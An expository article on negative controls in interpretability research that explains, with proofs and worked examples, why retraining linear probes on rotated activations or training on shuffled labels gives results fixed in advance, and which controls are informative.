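# Negative controls in interpretability that cannot fail by construction

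## What a negative control is, and when its result says nothing

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does by examining the numbers inside it. Typical findings are that one layer represents whether a film review is favourable, or that a particular neuron responds to cat faces. A negative control checks such a finding by repeating the analysis under conditions where the claimed effect should be absent if the claim is right, and seeing whether it is. Some negative controls cannot test the finding, because the mathematics of the method determines their outcome in advance. In the standard case, a researcher rotates a network's activations, retrains a simple classifier on them and sees whether its accuracy changes.

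### Activations, probes and rotations

A network processes its input in layers. At each layer it holds a list of numbers for that input, called the activation vector. A language model has one such vector for each token, which is a word or a piece of one. The model studied in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) has 1,280 numbers per token, but two are enough for an example. Suppose a layer holds (5, 0) when the network reads a favourable film review and (0, 5) when it reads a hostile one.

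A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression trained to predict a property from activation vectors. It multiplies each number in the vector by a weight and adds up the results. With weights (1, −1), the favourable review scores 5 and the hostile one −5, so a threshold at zero separates them. The score measures how far the activation vector reaches along the direction of the weights. Changes at right angles to that direction therefore do not affect the score, as *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) points out.

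The native coordinates are the axes in which the computer stores the activations, one per unit. In the example, each unit responds to one kind of review, but that alone doesn't show that each has its own meaning. A rotation multiplies every activation vector by the same orthogonal matrix, which keeps all lengths and angles. One such matrix turns (5, 0) into (3, 4) and (0, 5) into (−4, 3). Both vectors still have length 5 and are still at right angles, but both coordinates now respond to both reviews. A privileged basis is a set of axes that carries more structure or meaning than randomly chosen axes of the same space. Much of the debate about individual neurons is about whether the native coordinates form a privileged basis.

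Rotations also occur between real networks. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that the same small transformer, trained from different random starting points, develops closely matching activations that point in different directions. A sparse autoencoder (a model that rewrites activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a learned dictionary) from one training run failed badly when applied to the others. Rotating each run's activations by a single fitted matrix restored the explained variance to within 0.025 of the within-run baseline at every internal site.

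In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, the residual stream is the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. If it holds (2, 1) and a layer adds (0, 3), the next layer reads (2, 4). Each read and write passes through a matrix of learned weights, so, as Elhage and colleagues explain, one could rotate the whole stream and adjust those matrices to compensate. The coordinates would change, but the model would compute the same function. An MLP neuron is one unit of a transformer's feed-forward layer, taken just after a nonlinearity that, unlike the residual stream's reads and writes, acts on each coordinate separately. A common nonlinearity replaces negative numbers with zero, so (3, −2) becomes (3, 0). Rotating a vector before that step generally gives a different answer from rotating it afterwards, so the architecture gives at least one reason to expect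 the native axes to matter for MLP neurons.

### Controls in the laboratory and in epidemiology

Laboratory scientists have used negative controls for much longer than interpretability researchers have. Hunter, Koenig and Bind (2025), in *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework*, describe a test of whether caffeinated coffee raises blood pressure. The negative control is a group that drinks nothing and sits quietly, so their blood pressure should not change. If it does, something other than coffee is affecting it. A positive control is a case where the effect should appear. In a search for compounds that stop bacteria from forming a protective film, one well on the plate gets an antibiotic known to prevent the film completely. If the film grows there anyway, the experiment is broken. Hunter, Koenig and Bind add that usage is loose, and that some studies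 call a group on the current standard treatment a "negative control".

Epidemiologists mostly cannot assign exposures, so they look for a substitute variable. Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen popularised the practice in 2010. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) restates their two conditions. The substitute must have no causal link with the exposure or outcome under study, and it must share the sources of bias that could produce a false association. In a study of air pollution and deaths, for example, pollution on the day after the deaths cannot have caused them, but it varies with the same seasons and weather. If it predicts the deaths, the original association is suspect.

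The second condition allows the control to fail. A coin toss also has no causal link with mortality, but it would show no association however biased the study was. Researchers often don't examine this condition. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers with negative controls, in which 43.5% did not name the type of bias at issue and only 4.3% explained why the control should share it. Even a well-chosen control can miss a bias because there is too little data or because two biases cancel. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023), in *Negative controls: Concepts and caveats*, warn that negative controls may lack both specificity and sensitivity to the bias they are meant to detect.

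A famous negative control from neuroscience was useful because it failed. In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analysis software found spots in its brain whose signal predicted the emotional content of the photographs. The error came from testing many spots without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability needs similar checks, since several of its methods produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

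### Measuring what a result is worth

A control is vacuous for a claim when its outcome is equally likely whether the claim is true or false. Bayes' theorem makes the consequence exact. After a control comes out as the claim predicts (a "pass"), the odds on the claim are

$$\frac{P(\text{true}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{false}\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{true})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{false})}$$

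The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, determines how much the control's result should change belief in the claim. If a researcher starts at even odds and runs a control that a true claim passes 95% of the time and a false one 20% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds by 4.75 and raises belief in the claim to about 83%. A failure lowers it to about 6%. If true and false claims both always pass, the ratio is 1 and belief stays at 50%. Repeating that control on ten more models still leaves belief at 50%, although the results look more thorough. A control can also be almost uninformative. If true claims always pass and false ones pass 98% of the time, a pass raises belief only from 50% to 50.5%.

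Researchers will disagree about the starting odds, but they can often agree on the likelihood ratio. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* describes likelihoodism, a family of views on which statisticians should consider only whether evidence raises or lowers support for one hypothesis over another. The philosopher Deborah Mayo (2019) holds a related view in *Severe Testing*, that a claim has survived a severe test only if the test would very likely have exposed it as false if it were false. Her requirement rules out controls that every claim passes. The likelihood ratio also rules out controls that every claim fails, and interpretability has both kinds.

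### How the mathematics settles a control in advance

Rotating activations and then retraining a linear probe cannot change the result. In the film-review example, the rotated vectors (3, 4) and (−4, 3) score 5 and −5 under the weights (1.4, 0.2), the same scores as before the rotation, and retraining can find those weights as easily as it found the old ones. *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (2026) states the general property that a rotation-invariant learning algorithm produces identical predictions under any orthogonal transformation of its inputs. Accuracy therefore holds whether single units carry the information or it is spread out, though someone might expect it to hold only if the information is spread out.

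This can slip into a formal test without anyone noticing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends comparing a finding with the same analysis on *B* randomised versions of the system, and computing

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\text{number of randomised versions that score at least as high}}{B+1}$$

The paper's randomisations include random orthogonal transformations, and it suggests scoring probes by test accuracy. If the probe is rotation-invariant, every randomised version scores the same as the original. With twenty rotations, the p-value is 21/21 = 1, whether the network represents the property perfectly or not at all. The paper does not single out this pairing, but it does warn that different randomisations are suited to different questions.

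Other controls must score at chance. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes for parity (whether a count is odd or even) reached accuracies of 0.9997 to 1.000, while probes trained on shuffled labels averaged between 0.498 and 0.502. Shuffling removes the link between a sequence and its label, so on fresh data no probe can beat guessing on average, whatever the network has learned.

Random probe directions also have an average result that is fixed in advance, but the spread around that average is informative. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tests probes that separate evaluation prompts from ordinary use, and reports that random directions stay near an AUROC of 0.5 at every layer of six models. (AUROC is the chance that a random example of one class scores above a random example of the other.) The average has to be 0.5 because reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.8 into 0.2,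 and a random draw is equally likely to produce either. But if the two kinds of prompt differed strongly along most directions, single draws would land far from 0.5 on both sides. The narrow spread in the experiment is evidence against that. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) found that its random-label and random-direction controls differ more in spread than in average, so it scales its results by each control's own spread.

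The opposite failure is a control that always succeeds, which makes every claim look bad. This happens in causal abstraction, where researchers claim that a network implements a particular algorithm. They fit an alignment map between activations and the algorithm's variables, transplant part of the internal state from one input's run into another's, and count how often the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The control is a network with random weights, which should fail. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that under fairly weak assumptions an unrestricted map can match any network to any algorithm. In its experiments, randomly initialised language models scored 100% on a task that amounts to completing "Mary and John went out, and John gave a book to" with "Mary". With maps that flexible, a trained network that does implement the algorithm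 can score no better than a random one.

### Fixed references and free measurements

A control can be useful even when its outcome is predictable. Elhage and colleagues measured the kurtosis of residual-stream activations, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are, which equals 3 for a Gaussian. Theory predicts a value of 3 if the coordinates are arbitrary, and after a random rotation the measured value was almost exactly 3. The comparison was still informative because the native coordinates could also have given 3, but they turned out to be far more heavy-tailed. With the rotated probe, the control accuracy equals the original accuracy in every possible network, so comparing them gives no information.

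Shuffled labels are an intermediate case. The real probe's accuracy isn't fixed in advance, so comparing it with 0.5 is useful, but the researcher could have predicted the control's 0.5 without training it.

### Why the claim has to come first

Whether a control is vacuous depends on the claim. Shuffled-label probes cannot show whether a network computes parity, but they can expose a leak between training and test data, because a leak would push their accuracy above chance. Sutter and colleagues' perfect scores on random networks are very informative about the method but useless for judging a trained network. Elhage and colleagues rotated an entire model, weights included, in a way that leaves its function unchanged in exact arithmetic, so an unchanged loss could not show whether the native coordinates had any meaning. They were testing a different hypothesis, that the model relied on its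 native coordinates because computers round their numbers, and rounding error could have made the rotated model worse. The average damage was smaller than the noise between random seeds, which counted against that explanation.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* includes a negative control that worked. The paper tested whether the direction that represents safety turns unusually far when a model is distilled (trained on another model's outputs). For comparison, it built 38 directions in the same way from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". Directions in these models generally turned by 30° to 35°, and the safety direction was not an outlier. The control was informative because the comparison directions could have turned much less, which would have supported the claim that the safety direction turns unusually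 far. The same control would have been irrelevant if the claim had been only that the safety direction turns at all.

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Morcos and Leavitt make the general case for stating claims before testing them. They argue that the field relies too heavily on intuition, and they blame a shortage of falsifiable hypotheses, the appeal of visualisations, unverified methods, too little quantification and too few studies with human users. They also ask researchers to establish whether a result reflects the system or merely the method. A vacuous control cannot establish this, even when the hypothesis is well formed. For example, "single units carry this information" is falsifiable, but retraining a probe on rotated activations will never falsify it.

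Their worked example starts with the claim that feature-selective neurons are "the foundation" of network function, which they reject as too vague to test. Predicting that such neurons exist is better, but finding some proves little without a baseline. In their strongest version, they predict that removing curve-selective neurons will lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to each neuron's selectivity. They also include a rival hypothesis, that removing directions that represent curves but combine many neurons might do more damage. They write that the network should be called more reliant on combinations than on single neurons only if this second hypothesis holds.

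## Why rotating activations cannot change a linear probe's accuracy

In the film-review example, a retrained probe could recover its old scores on rotated activations. A few lines of algebra prove that most commonly used probes always recover them.

### The proof for ridge regression

Ridge regression is least-squares regression with a penalty on large weights. Put the activation vectors for $n$ training inputs into the rows of a matrix $X$, which has $d$ columns, one per unit. Put the values to predict into a vector $y$. Ridge picks the weights $w$ that minimise $\|Xw-y\|^2+\lambda\|w\|^2$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution has a closed form:

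$$w=(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y$$

The transpose of a rotation matrix $R$ undoes the rotation, so $R^\top R=RR^\top=I$. Rotating the data replaces $X$ with $XR$, and ridge then gives

$$\begin{aligned}
w_R&=(R^\top X^\top XR+\lambda I)^{-1}R^\top X^\top y\\
&=\big(R^\top(X^\top X+\lambda I)R\big)^{-1}R^\top X^\top y\\
&=R^\top(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}RR^\top X^\top y\\
&=R^\top w
\end{aligned}$$

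The second line replaces $I$ with $R^\top R$, so that $R^\top$ and $R$ factor out of the bracket. This works because the penalty is the same for every coordinate. The third line inverts the product, and the last line cancels $RR^\top$.

The new weights are therefore the old ones, rotated. A new input $x$ becomes $xR$, and its prediction is $xRR^\top w=xw$. Because the predictions don't change, neither does any metric that depends only on predictions and labels, including accuracy and AUROC. Researchers often choose $\lambda$ by comparing scores on validation data, and rotation doesn't affect that choice because each value of $\lambda$ gets the same score as before. An intercept makes no difference either, because subtracting the mean and then rotating gives the same vectors as rotating and then subtracting the mean.

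The proof holds for any $X$, whether it contains activations from a trained network, an untrained one, or random numbers. The result of this control therefore has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 for any claim about the network.

Lenartowicz and Plisiecki (2026), in *Cheap and Powerful Tests for Supervised Subspaces*, prove a version of the result for ordinary least squares. They find a few directions in word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words) that together predict ratings such as how pleasant a word is. Rotating these directions among themselves leaves the held-out predictions unchanged, which lets them choose axes that are easier to read without repeating their significance test. The test covers the directions only as a set, so it doesn't give a p-value for any single rotated axis.

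### A worked example with two data points

Suppose we fit ridge regression with penalty 1 and no intercept to two inputs, (1, 0) with target 1 and (0, 1) with target 0. The weights are (0.5, 0), so the predictions are 0.5 and 0. A 45-degree rotation moves the inputs to about (0.707, 0.707) and (−0.707, 0.707). Refitting gives weights of about (0.354, 0.354), which use both units instead of one, but the predictions are still 0.5 and 0.

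The lasso penalises the sum of the absolute weights (the L1 norm) instead of the sum of their squares. If the loss is half the squared error plus 0.25 times the L1 norm, the lasso gives the weights (0.75, 0) on the original points and predicts 0.75 and 0. On the rotated points it gives (0.457, 0.457) and predicts about 0.65 and 0.

| | Ridge, before | Ridge, after | Lasso, before | Lasso, after |
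|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | (0.5, 0) | (0.354, 0.354) | (0.75, 0) | (0.457, 0.457) |
| Prediction for the first point | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Prediction for the second point | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The difference comes from how each penalty depends on the weights. Fitting both targets perfectly takes the weights (1, 0) before the rotation and (0.707, 0.707) after it. The squares add up to 1 in both cases, but the absolute values add up to 1 before and 1.414 after. The lasso penalty for a perfect fit is therefore 41% larger in the rotated coordinates, so the lasso produces a worse fit there.

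Even so, a classifier that labels anything above 0.3 positive would get both points right in all four columns. Rotation can change the accuracy of a method that depends on the coordinates, but it doesn't always.

### From ridge to other probes

The same reasoning covers any probe that minimises a loss on the scores $x\cdot w$ plus a penalty on the length of $w$. For every candidate $w$ on the original data, $R^\top w$ gives the same scores on the rotated data and has the same length, so the loss and penalty are unchanged. Therefore, if $w$ is the unique minimiser on the original data, training on the rotated data has the unique minimiser $R^\top w$. Logistic regression with an L2 penalty, probably the most common probe in interpretability, and linear support vector machines both fit this description.

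Some researchers stop training a probe before gradient descent converges, but rotating the activations still cannot change its accuracy if training starts from zero weights. Each gradient is a weighted sum of the training vectors, so the first gradient on rotated data is the original gradient, rotated. After one step, the probe's weights are therefore rotated in the same way and give the same scores. The next gradient is then rotated too, and the same holds at every later step. *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* proves this for logistic loss in the limit of very small steps, at any stopping point.

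Simpler methods behave the same way:

- A difference-of-means probe uses the average activation of one class minus that of the other as its direction. Both averages rotate with the data, and so does their difference.
- A linear discriminant multiplies that difference by the inverse of the covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Rotation turns $\Sigma^{-1}$ into $R^\top\Sigma^{-1}R$, which again gives rotated weights and identical scores.
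- Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the data vary most. Those directions rotate with the data, so each input keeps its position along each component, up to an arbitrary choice of sign. (If two components have exactly equal variance, PCA can also mix them.) A probe on these positions inherits the invariance, even if it is a lasso.

Multiplying $X$ by any invertible matrix, not just a rotation, leaves the predictions of ordinary least squares unchanged after refitting. Without a penalty, the fit depends only on which sets of predictions the columns of $X$ can produce, and an invertible matrix doesn't change those sets. For example, scaling a single unit by a factor of 1,000 has no effect on the refitted predictions. Linear discriminants with an unmodified covariance matrix share this property. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki likewise state that ordinary least squares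 is invariant to any invertible map, that ridge with an equal penalty on all coordinates is invariant to rotations, and that the proof does not cover the lasso, the elastic net (a mix of L1 and L2 penalties) or ridge with unequal penalties.

Learning theorists had a name for this property long before interpretability researchers needed one. Andrew Ng used it in 2004, in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, to compare how many examples different algorithms need. Warmuth, Kotłowski and colleagues (2024), in *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets*, call an algorithm rotation invariant if, for every orthogonal matrix $U$,

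$$\hat y(Ux\mid XU^\top,y)=\hat y(x\mid X,y)$$

The left side is the prediction for a rotated input after training on rotated data. The fitted weights rotate with the data (they are equivariant), and the predictions stay the same (they are invariant).

Their definition also covers algorithms with a random start, for which the predictions before and after rotation need only have the same probability distribution. It therefore includes any neural network trained by gradient descent whose first layer is fully connected and has starting weights drawn from a rotationally symmetric distribution, such as independent Gaussians. Replacing the linear probe with a deeper one of this kind would not fix the control. Accuracy might change a little after a rotation, but only as it would with a new random seed.

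The same papers prove that the invariance has a cost. Suppose the target is a single coordinate plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and the training set holds $m$ examples per dimension. Warmuth and colleagues show that, in their setting, every rotation-invariant algorithm has an expected error of at least

$$\frac{d-1}{d}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+m}$$

With 1,280 dimensions, noise variance 1 and 5,120 examples, this comes to 0.2, on a scale where always predicting zero scores 1. An invariant algorithm performs equally well on every rotated version of a problem, so it cannot exploit the fact that the target is a single unit. For logistic regression on Gaussian inputs, *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* finds that the avoidable error of any invariant method is at least of order $(d-1)/n$. A method that favours sparse weights can achieve an error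 of order $s\log d/n$, where $s$ is the number of coordinates that matter. With one relevant unit among 1,280, and ignoring constants, the numerators are 1,279 and about 7.

Invariance is useful when the question is whether a layer contains some information, because the answer shouldn't depend on the choice of axes. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, point out that two systems can carry out the same computation with different hidden coordinates, and argue that a probe should give stable answers across such differences. For a network's final readout layer, they derive a family of probes that do, the simplest of which are linear probes. The same invariance is a problem when a researcher uses the probe to study the axes themselves.

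### What makes accuracy change, and what a change means

In a real experiment, accuracy can still change after rotation if part of the pipeline treats coordinates separately. L1 penalties do this, as the example showed, and so do decision trees, because each split looks at one coordinate. Suppose the label is whether the first of two independent Gaussian coordinates is positive. A tree with one split gets 100% accuracy before a 45-degree rotation and 75% after it. Optimisers such as Adam, which adjust the step size for each coordinate, can also give different results if training stops early.

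Scaling each coordinate to unit variance is easier to overlook, since many researchers do it by default. *To See or To Please* (2026) probes vision-language models with a typical pipeline that scales each coordinate, reduces the result to 128 principal components and fits a logistic regression. Suppose that one coordinate is noise with a standard deviation of 10 and another carries the label with a standard deviation of 1. Scaling gives both a standard deviation of 1. If the researcher first rotates the data by 45 degrees, each new coordinate mixes the two and has a standard deviation of about 7.1. Scaling then leaves a standard deviation of 1.4 in the noise direction and 0.14 in the label direction. A penalised probe now needs a weight seven times as large to use the label, which makes the penalty fifty times as large. A PCA step that keeps only the largest components may discard the label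 altogether.

Applying PCA before scaling restores the invariance. So does using ordinary least squares after scaling, since it does not depend on scale.

Rounding can also affect a probe's accuracy. If one of 1,280 units has the value 1,000 and the rest have values near 1, a random rotation spreads the large value across all the coordinates, giving each a typical size of about 28. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, neighbouring numbers are about 0.008 apart near 1 but 0.125 apart near 28, so small differences between inputs can disappear. Rotating in 32-bit or 64-bit precision avoids most of this loss.

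Suppose accuracy drops from 90% to 86% after a rotation. In the scaling example, removing the scaler would eliminate the drop without changing the network. The drop shows that this pipeline depends on the axes, which anyone could have learned by reading the code. It may also reflect something about the network, and a researcher can look for evidence of this by trying a hundred random rotations. If the native axes were no better than random ones, the original accuracy would look like another draw from the rotated results. If it is higher than all of them, that is evidence that the native axes are unusual for that pipeline. The reason may be uninteresting, such as a few units having much larger values than the others.

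A test of whether individual units carry a label should limit how many units the probe can use. Two papers do this, and in both the outcome depends on the data. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) compares native and random axes using only the top 50 neurons, so the probe cannot make up for a bad set of axes by combining all of them. *DSReg* (2026) uses a random rotation to mix the known state variables of simulated environments, then fits a second rotation meant to recover them. It compares probes before and after the second rotation, allowing each probe only a few coordinates. Such a sparse probe has the right form only when the coordinates line up with the physical variables.

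### Rotating the data but keeping the old probe

The opposite mistake is to rotate the activations and test the old probe without retraining it. The old probe gives the rotated input $xR$ the score $xRw$, which is the score the weights $Rw$ would give the original $x$. If $R$ is Haar-random (drawn uniformly from all rotations), $Rw$ points in a uniformly random direction. Testing the old probe on randomly rotated activations is therefore the same as testing a random direction on the original activations.

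If a probe is not retrained after the activations are randomly rotated, its average AUROC is 0.5 however well the network represents the property. Its accuracy at a fixed threshold can average slightly more or less than 50% if one class has longer activation vectors, because rotation preserves length, but this deviation doesn't depend on the vectors' directions either.

Individual random directions also have AUROCs close to 0.5 when there are many dimensions. Suppose the two classes form round Gaussian clouds in 1,280 dimensions, with centres three standard deviations apart. The best direction then has an AUROC of 0.98. A random direction typically captures about one thirty-sixth of the gap between the centres, which puts its AUROC within 0.02 or 0.03 of 0.5. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, which ran the random-direction version, used 100 test examples per class, so sampling error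 alone moves an AUROC by about 0.04. The paper concludes that its probes succeed because of the direction they learned, not because of a property present along any direction. This is correct, but nearly every successful probe in a space that large would pass the same test.

Frozen probes are more useful when the rotation comes from the networks being compared, because the result could be anything from full transfer to none. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* applied probes from base models, unchanged, to their distilled versions. If the classes were two equal round clouds and the safety direction had turned by 30 degrees, a transferred probe should keep cos 30°, or 87%, of the separation between classes. The probes kept between 88% and 98%. The paper suggests that part of the rotation was at right angles to the probes' weights, where it has no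 effect on the scores, though it treats the pattern as exploratory.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* shows that transfer between networks can fail even when the information is present, because it is in different coordinates. In one experiment with small transformers trained from independent starting points, reconstructing activations across runs gave an explained variance between −1.53 and −0.58, where anything below zero is worse than always guessing the average activation. After one fitted rotation, it rose to between 0.965 and 0.987. The fitted rotations also looked like uniform random draws, with distances from the identity matrix between 10.80 and 11.25, close to the 11.31 expected of a random rotation in 64 dimensions.

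### Permuting units and projecting to fewer dimensions

The proof above also covers shuffling a layer's units into the same new order for every input, because a permutation matrix is orthogonal. Permutation is a vacuous control for more methods than rotation is. The lasso gives the same predictions after permutation, because reordering the weights doesn't change the sum of their absolute values. Per-coordinate scaling, decision trees and Adam also treat a unit the same wherever it is in the list, apart from the effects of random seeds and how the software breaks ties.

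A permutation test can fail when the method depends on order. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, to read a network's weights and name the task it was trained on. As one control, the paper reordered the network's hidden units and adjusted the connections to match. On 4,096 random inputs, the outputs moved by less than 0.00001, so a faithful reading should not change. No theorem guarantees that a language model will give the same answer when the numbers are reordered, so the control could have exposed a problem. In practice, the paper reports that the control was "close to trivial" for Claude.

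Unlike rotation, random projection to fewer dimensions discards information. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect whether a language model represents notions such as intention and obligation when it assigns blame. In one comparison, they multiplied each activation vector by a random matrix that reduced it to 64 numbers, then trained the same kind of probe on the result. They call this a compression comparison, not a chance baseline, because the 64 numbers still come from the original activations. Their shuffled-label probes stayed near chance in all five models. Probes trained on the full activations generally beat those trained on the 64 numbers.

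How much accuracy remains after a random projection depends on how the signal compares with the variation around it. Take two round Gaussian clouds in 4,096 dimensions, the width of the largest models in that study, again with centres three standard deviations apart. The best linear classifier is 93% accurate. A random projection to 64 dimensions shrinks the gap between the centres, relative to the noise, to about an eighth, and the best possible accuracy falls to 57%. But if the activations varied along only 20 directions, the same projection would almost surely preserve all the information, and an unpenalised probe would lose no accuracy. The score after projection is therefore not evidence for or against the full probe having found something special.

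Random projection also provides no information about individual units. Multiplying a Gaussian random matrix by a rotation produces another matrix with the same distribution, so native and rotated activations would give the same distribution of results.

### Similarity measures that ignore rotation

Researchers also compare whole representations, for example to ask whether two networks organise the same images alike. Several standard measures do not change when one of the networks is rotated:

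- Representational similarity analysis (RSA) computes the distance between every pair of inputs in each network, then correlates the two sets of distances. Rotation preserves distances, and also the angles that cosine similarity uses. One common version is an exception. Correlation distance first subtracts each vector's average over its units, and a general rotation changes that average.
- Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the matrices of inner products between inputs. After a rotation the matrix is $XRR^\top X^\top=XX^\top$, the same as before.
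- Procrustes distance searches for the rotation that best aligns two representations and measures the remaining mismatch. The search simply undoes any rotation that a researcher adds.

If two networks score 0.9 on linear CKA, they will still score 0.9 after a random rotation of either network's activations, so the score cannot show whether their individual units correspond. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) introduces a measure that does respond to rotation because it matches unit to unit, which makes it possible to compare native and rotated axes.

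Weng, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing*, use rotation to show what different measures depend on. They study models that turn images and captions into vectors and match them by similarity. Rotating only the caption vectors of one such model did not change neighbourhood agreement, which counts how many of an image's 50 nearest neighbours have captions that are also neighbours of its own caption. This measure never compares an image vector directly with a caption vector. Retrieval does, and the rate at which the correct match came first fell by 47.2 percentage points. Rotating the image and caption vectors together changed neither measure. Randomly reassigning the captions lowered both, cutting neighbourhood agreement by 96.2%.

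Mismatching the inputs in this way is a better control for similarity measures than rotation, because a measure of agreement between networks should fall when the pairs are wrong. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) applied this control to eight measures and found that only three returned to zero. Another, angular CKA, came out at π/2, which is its correct value for no agreement. The check still matters, because someone who assumed that zero always means "unrelated" would misread several of the measures.

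| Method | Changes that leave its results the same | Control that this makes vacuous |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares; linear discriminant with full covariance | Any invertible linear map | Rotating, permuting or rescaling units, then refitting |
| Ridge; L2-regularised logistic regression; gradient descent from zero; difference of means; PCA | Rotations and permutations | Rotating or permuting units, then refitting |
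| Neural probe with a Gaussian-initialised first layer, trained by gradient descent | Rotations and permutations, apart from seed noise | Rotating or permuting units, then retraining |
| Lasso; elastic net; decision tree; penalised probe after per-coordinate scaling | Permutations | Permuting units, then refitting |
| RSA with Euclidean or cosine distance; linear CKA; Procrustes distance | Rotations and permutations of either network | Rotating or permuting one network before comparing |

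### Published uses and a proper job for the test

Searches of arXiv and the wider web found no published study that retrains a full linear probe on rotated activations and presents the unchanged accuracy as evidence about a network. The closest is the dead-salmon paper described earlier, whose options include both random orthogonal transformations and test accuracy. Most published experiments that rotate activations also change something else. For instance, *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) rotates a layer and retrains the network's later layers, which may not recover the original performance. The rotate-and-retrain control is therefore better described as an easy mistake to make than as a widespread error in the literature.

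The test is still a good way to check code because its result is known in advance. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) probes video-language models for whether they have seen enough of a clip to answer a question. It distinguishes comparisons that are at chance by construction, which "only verify the wiring", from informative baselines that could carry real signal. One such baseline, a probe on brightness, contrast and motion, scored between 0.576 and 0.659.

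A rotation check on a probing pipeline should compare individual predictions rather than accuracies, since different sets of predictions can have the same accuracy. With an L2-penalised probe, no scaling step, a converged solver and 64-bit numbers, the predictions before and after rotation should agree to several decimal places. If they don't, the code may be rotating the training and test sets by different matrices, multiplying along the wrong dimension or scaling coordinates in a step the researcher forgot. Rotating only the test set is a useful second check because the predictions should then change. If they don't, the code is not applying the rotation.

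## Shuffled labels, control tasks and selectivity

Unlike rotation, which changes the activations, some controls change only the labels. The simplest is the shuffled-label control, where a probe should score at chance on held-out examples, as with the parity probes earlier. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced control tasks, which also use random labels, but a probe can do well on them, so their outcome isn't known in advance.

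### Why shuffled labels give chance accuracy

Suppose there are $K$ equally likely classes and every example gets its label from an independent random draw. The trained probe depends on the activations and the training labels. The label $y$ of a held-out example is independent of both, so it is also independent of the probe's prediction $\hat y$:

$$P(\hat y=y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}P(\hat y=k)\,P(y=k)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}P(\hat y=k)=\frac{1}{K}$$

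This holds for any activations and any probe, so a linear probe on a trained network and a billion-parameter probe on random numbers have the same expected accuracy.

Class proportions and the way the data is split can change a probe's score on shuffled labels, but they don't change the conclusion. If 90% of examples belong to one class, a probe can score 90% on shuffled labels by always predicting that class, so the baseline is 90%. Permuting a fixed set of labels can also push accuracy below chance. If 500 of 1,000 labels are positive and a researcher holds out one positive example, the remaining 999 contain 499 positives and 500 negatives. A probe that predicts the more common training label will get the held-out example wrong, and the same happens if that example is negative. Keeping the classes balanced in both the training and held-out data prevents this.

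*To See or To Please* uses a control of this kind. The paper trained probes to tell whether a vision-language model had received a real photograph or a black image, and their balanced accuracy reached at least 0.99 in all nine models. For the control, it took 1,000 hidden states from three of the models, all produced with real photographs, and labelled half of them 0 and half 1 at random. Averaged over layers, the probes scored 0.486, 0.485 and 0.478, and no layer exceeded 0.530. (With 1,000 examples, accuracy varies by about 0.02 from one random labelling to the next.)

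The paper's control was meant to rule out that any two kinds of input are trivially separable in a transformer's hidden states. But the two groups in the control are random halves of one kind of input, so no network could have separated them on held-out data. A better control would compare the photographs with slightly darkened copies. If probes separated those at 0.99 too, the original result would show little more than that changes to an image reach the hidden states. The paper concludes from its probes only that the hidden states register the missing image, and that conclusion doesn't need the random-label control.

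Other papers draw similar conclusions from shuffled labels. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) trained probes in 13 language models on a three-way classification of the evidence available before the model answers. Accuracy was between 0.69 and 0.91 with the real labels and averaged 0.332 with shuffled ones. The paper concludes that the probes depend on meaningful labels rather than separating arbitrary classes. However, no classifier can separate arbitrary classes on new data, so that was never possible.

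*Inferring continuous cognitive traits from limited neuroimaging data* (2026) presents a network trained to predict people's scores on a mental rotation test from brain scans, and cites its failure with shuffled scores as evidence against spurious correlations. But if the network had predicted the real scores from signs of age in the scans, it would still have failed with shuffled scores, because shuffling also breaks the link between scores and age.

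### What the control can catch

Data leaks can push accuracy on shuffled labels above chance. The simplest leak is scoring the probe on its own training examples. Another is choosing features before splitting the data. If a researcher picks the ten out of 10,000 units that correlate best with the labels of 100 examples, then sets some of those examples aside for testing, a probe will usually score well above chance even if the activations are pure noise. Shuffling the labels before choosing the units exposes this leak.

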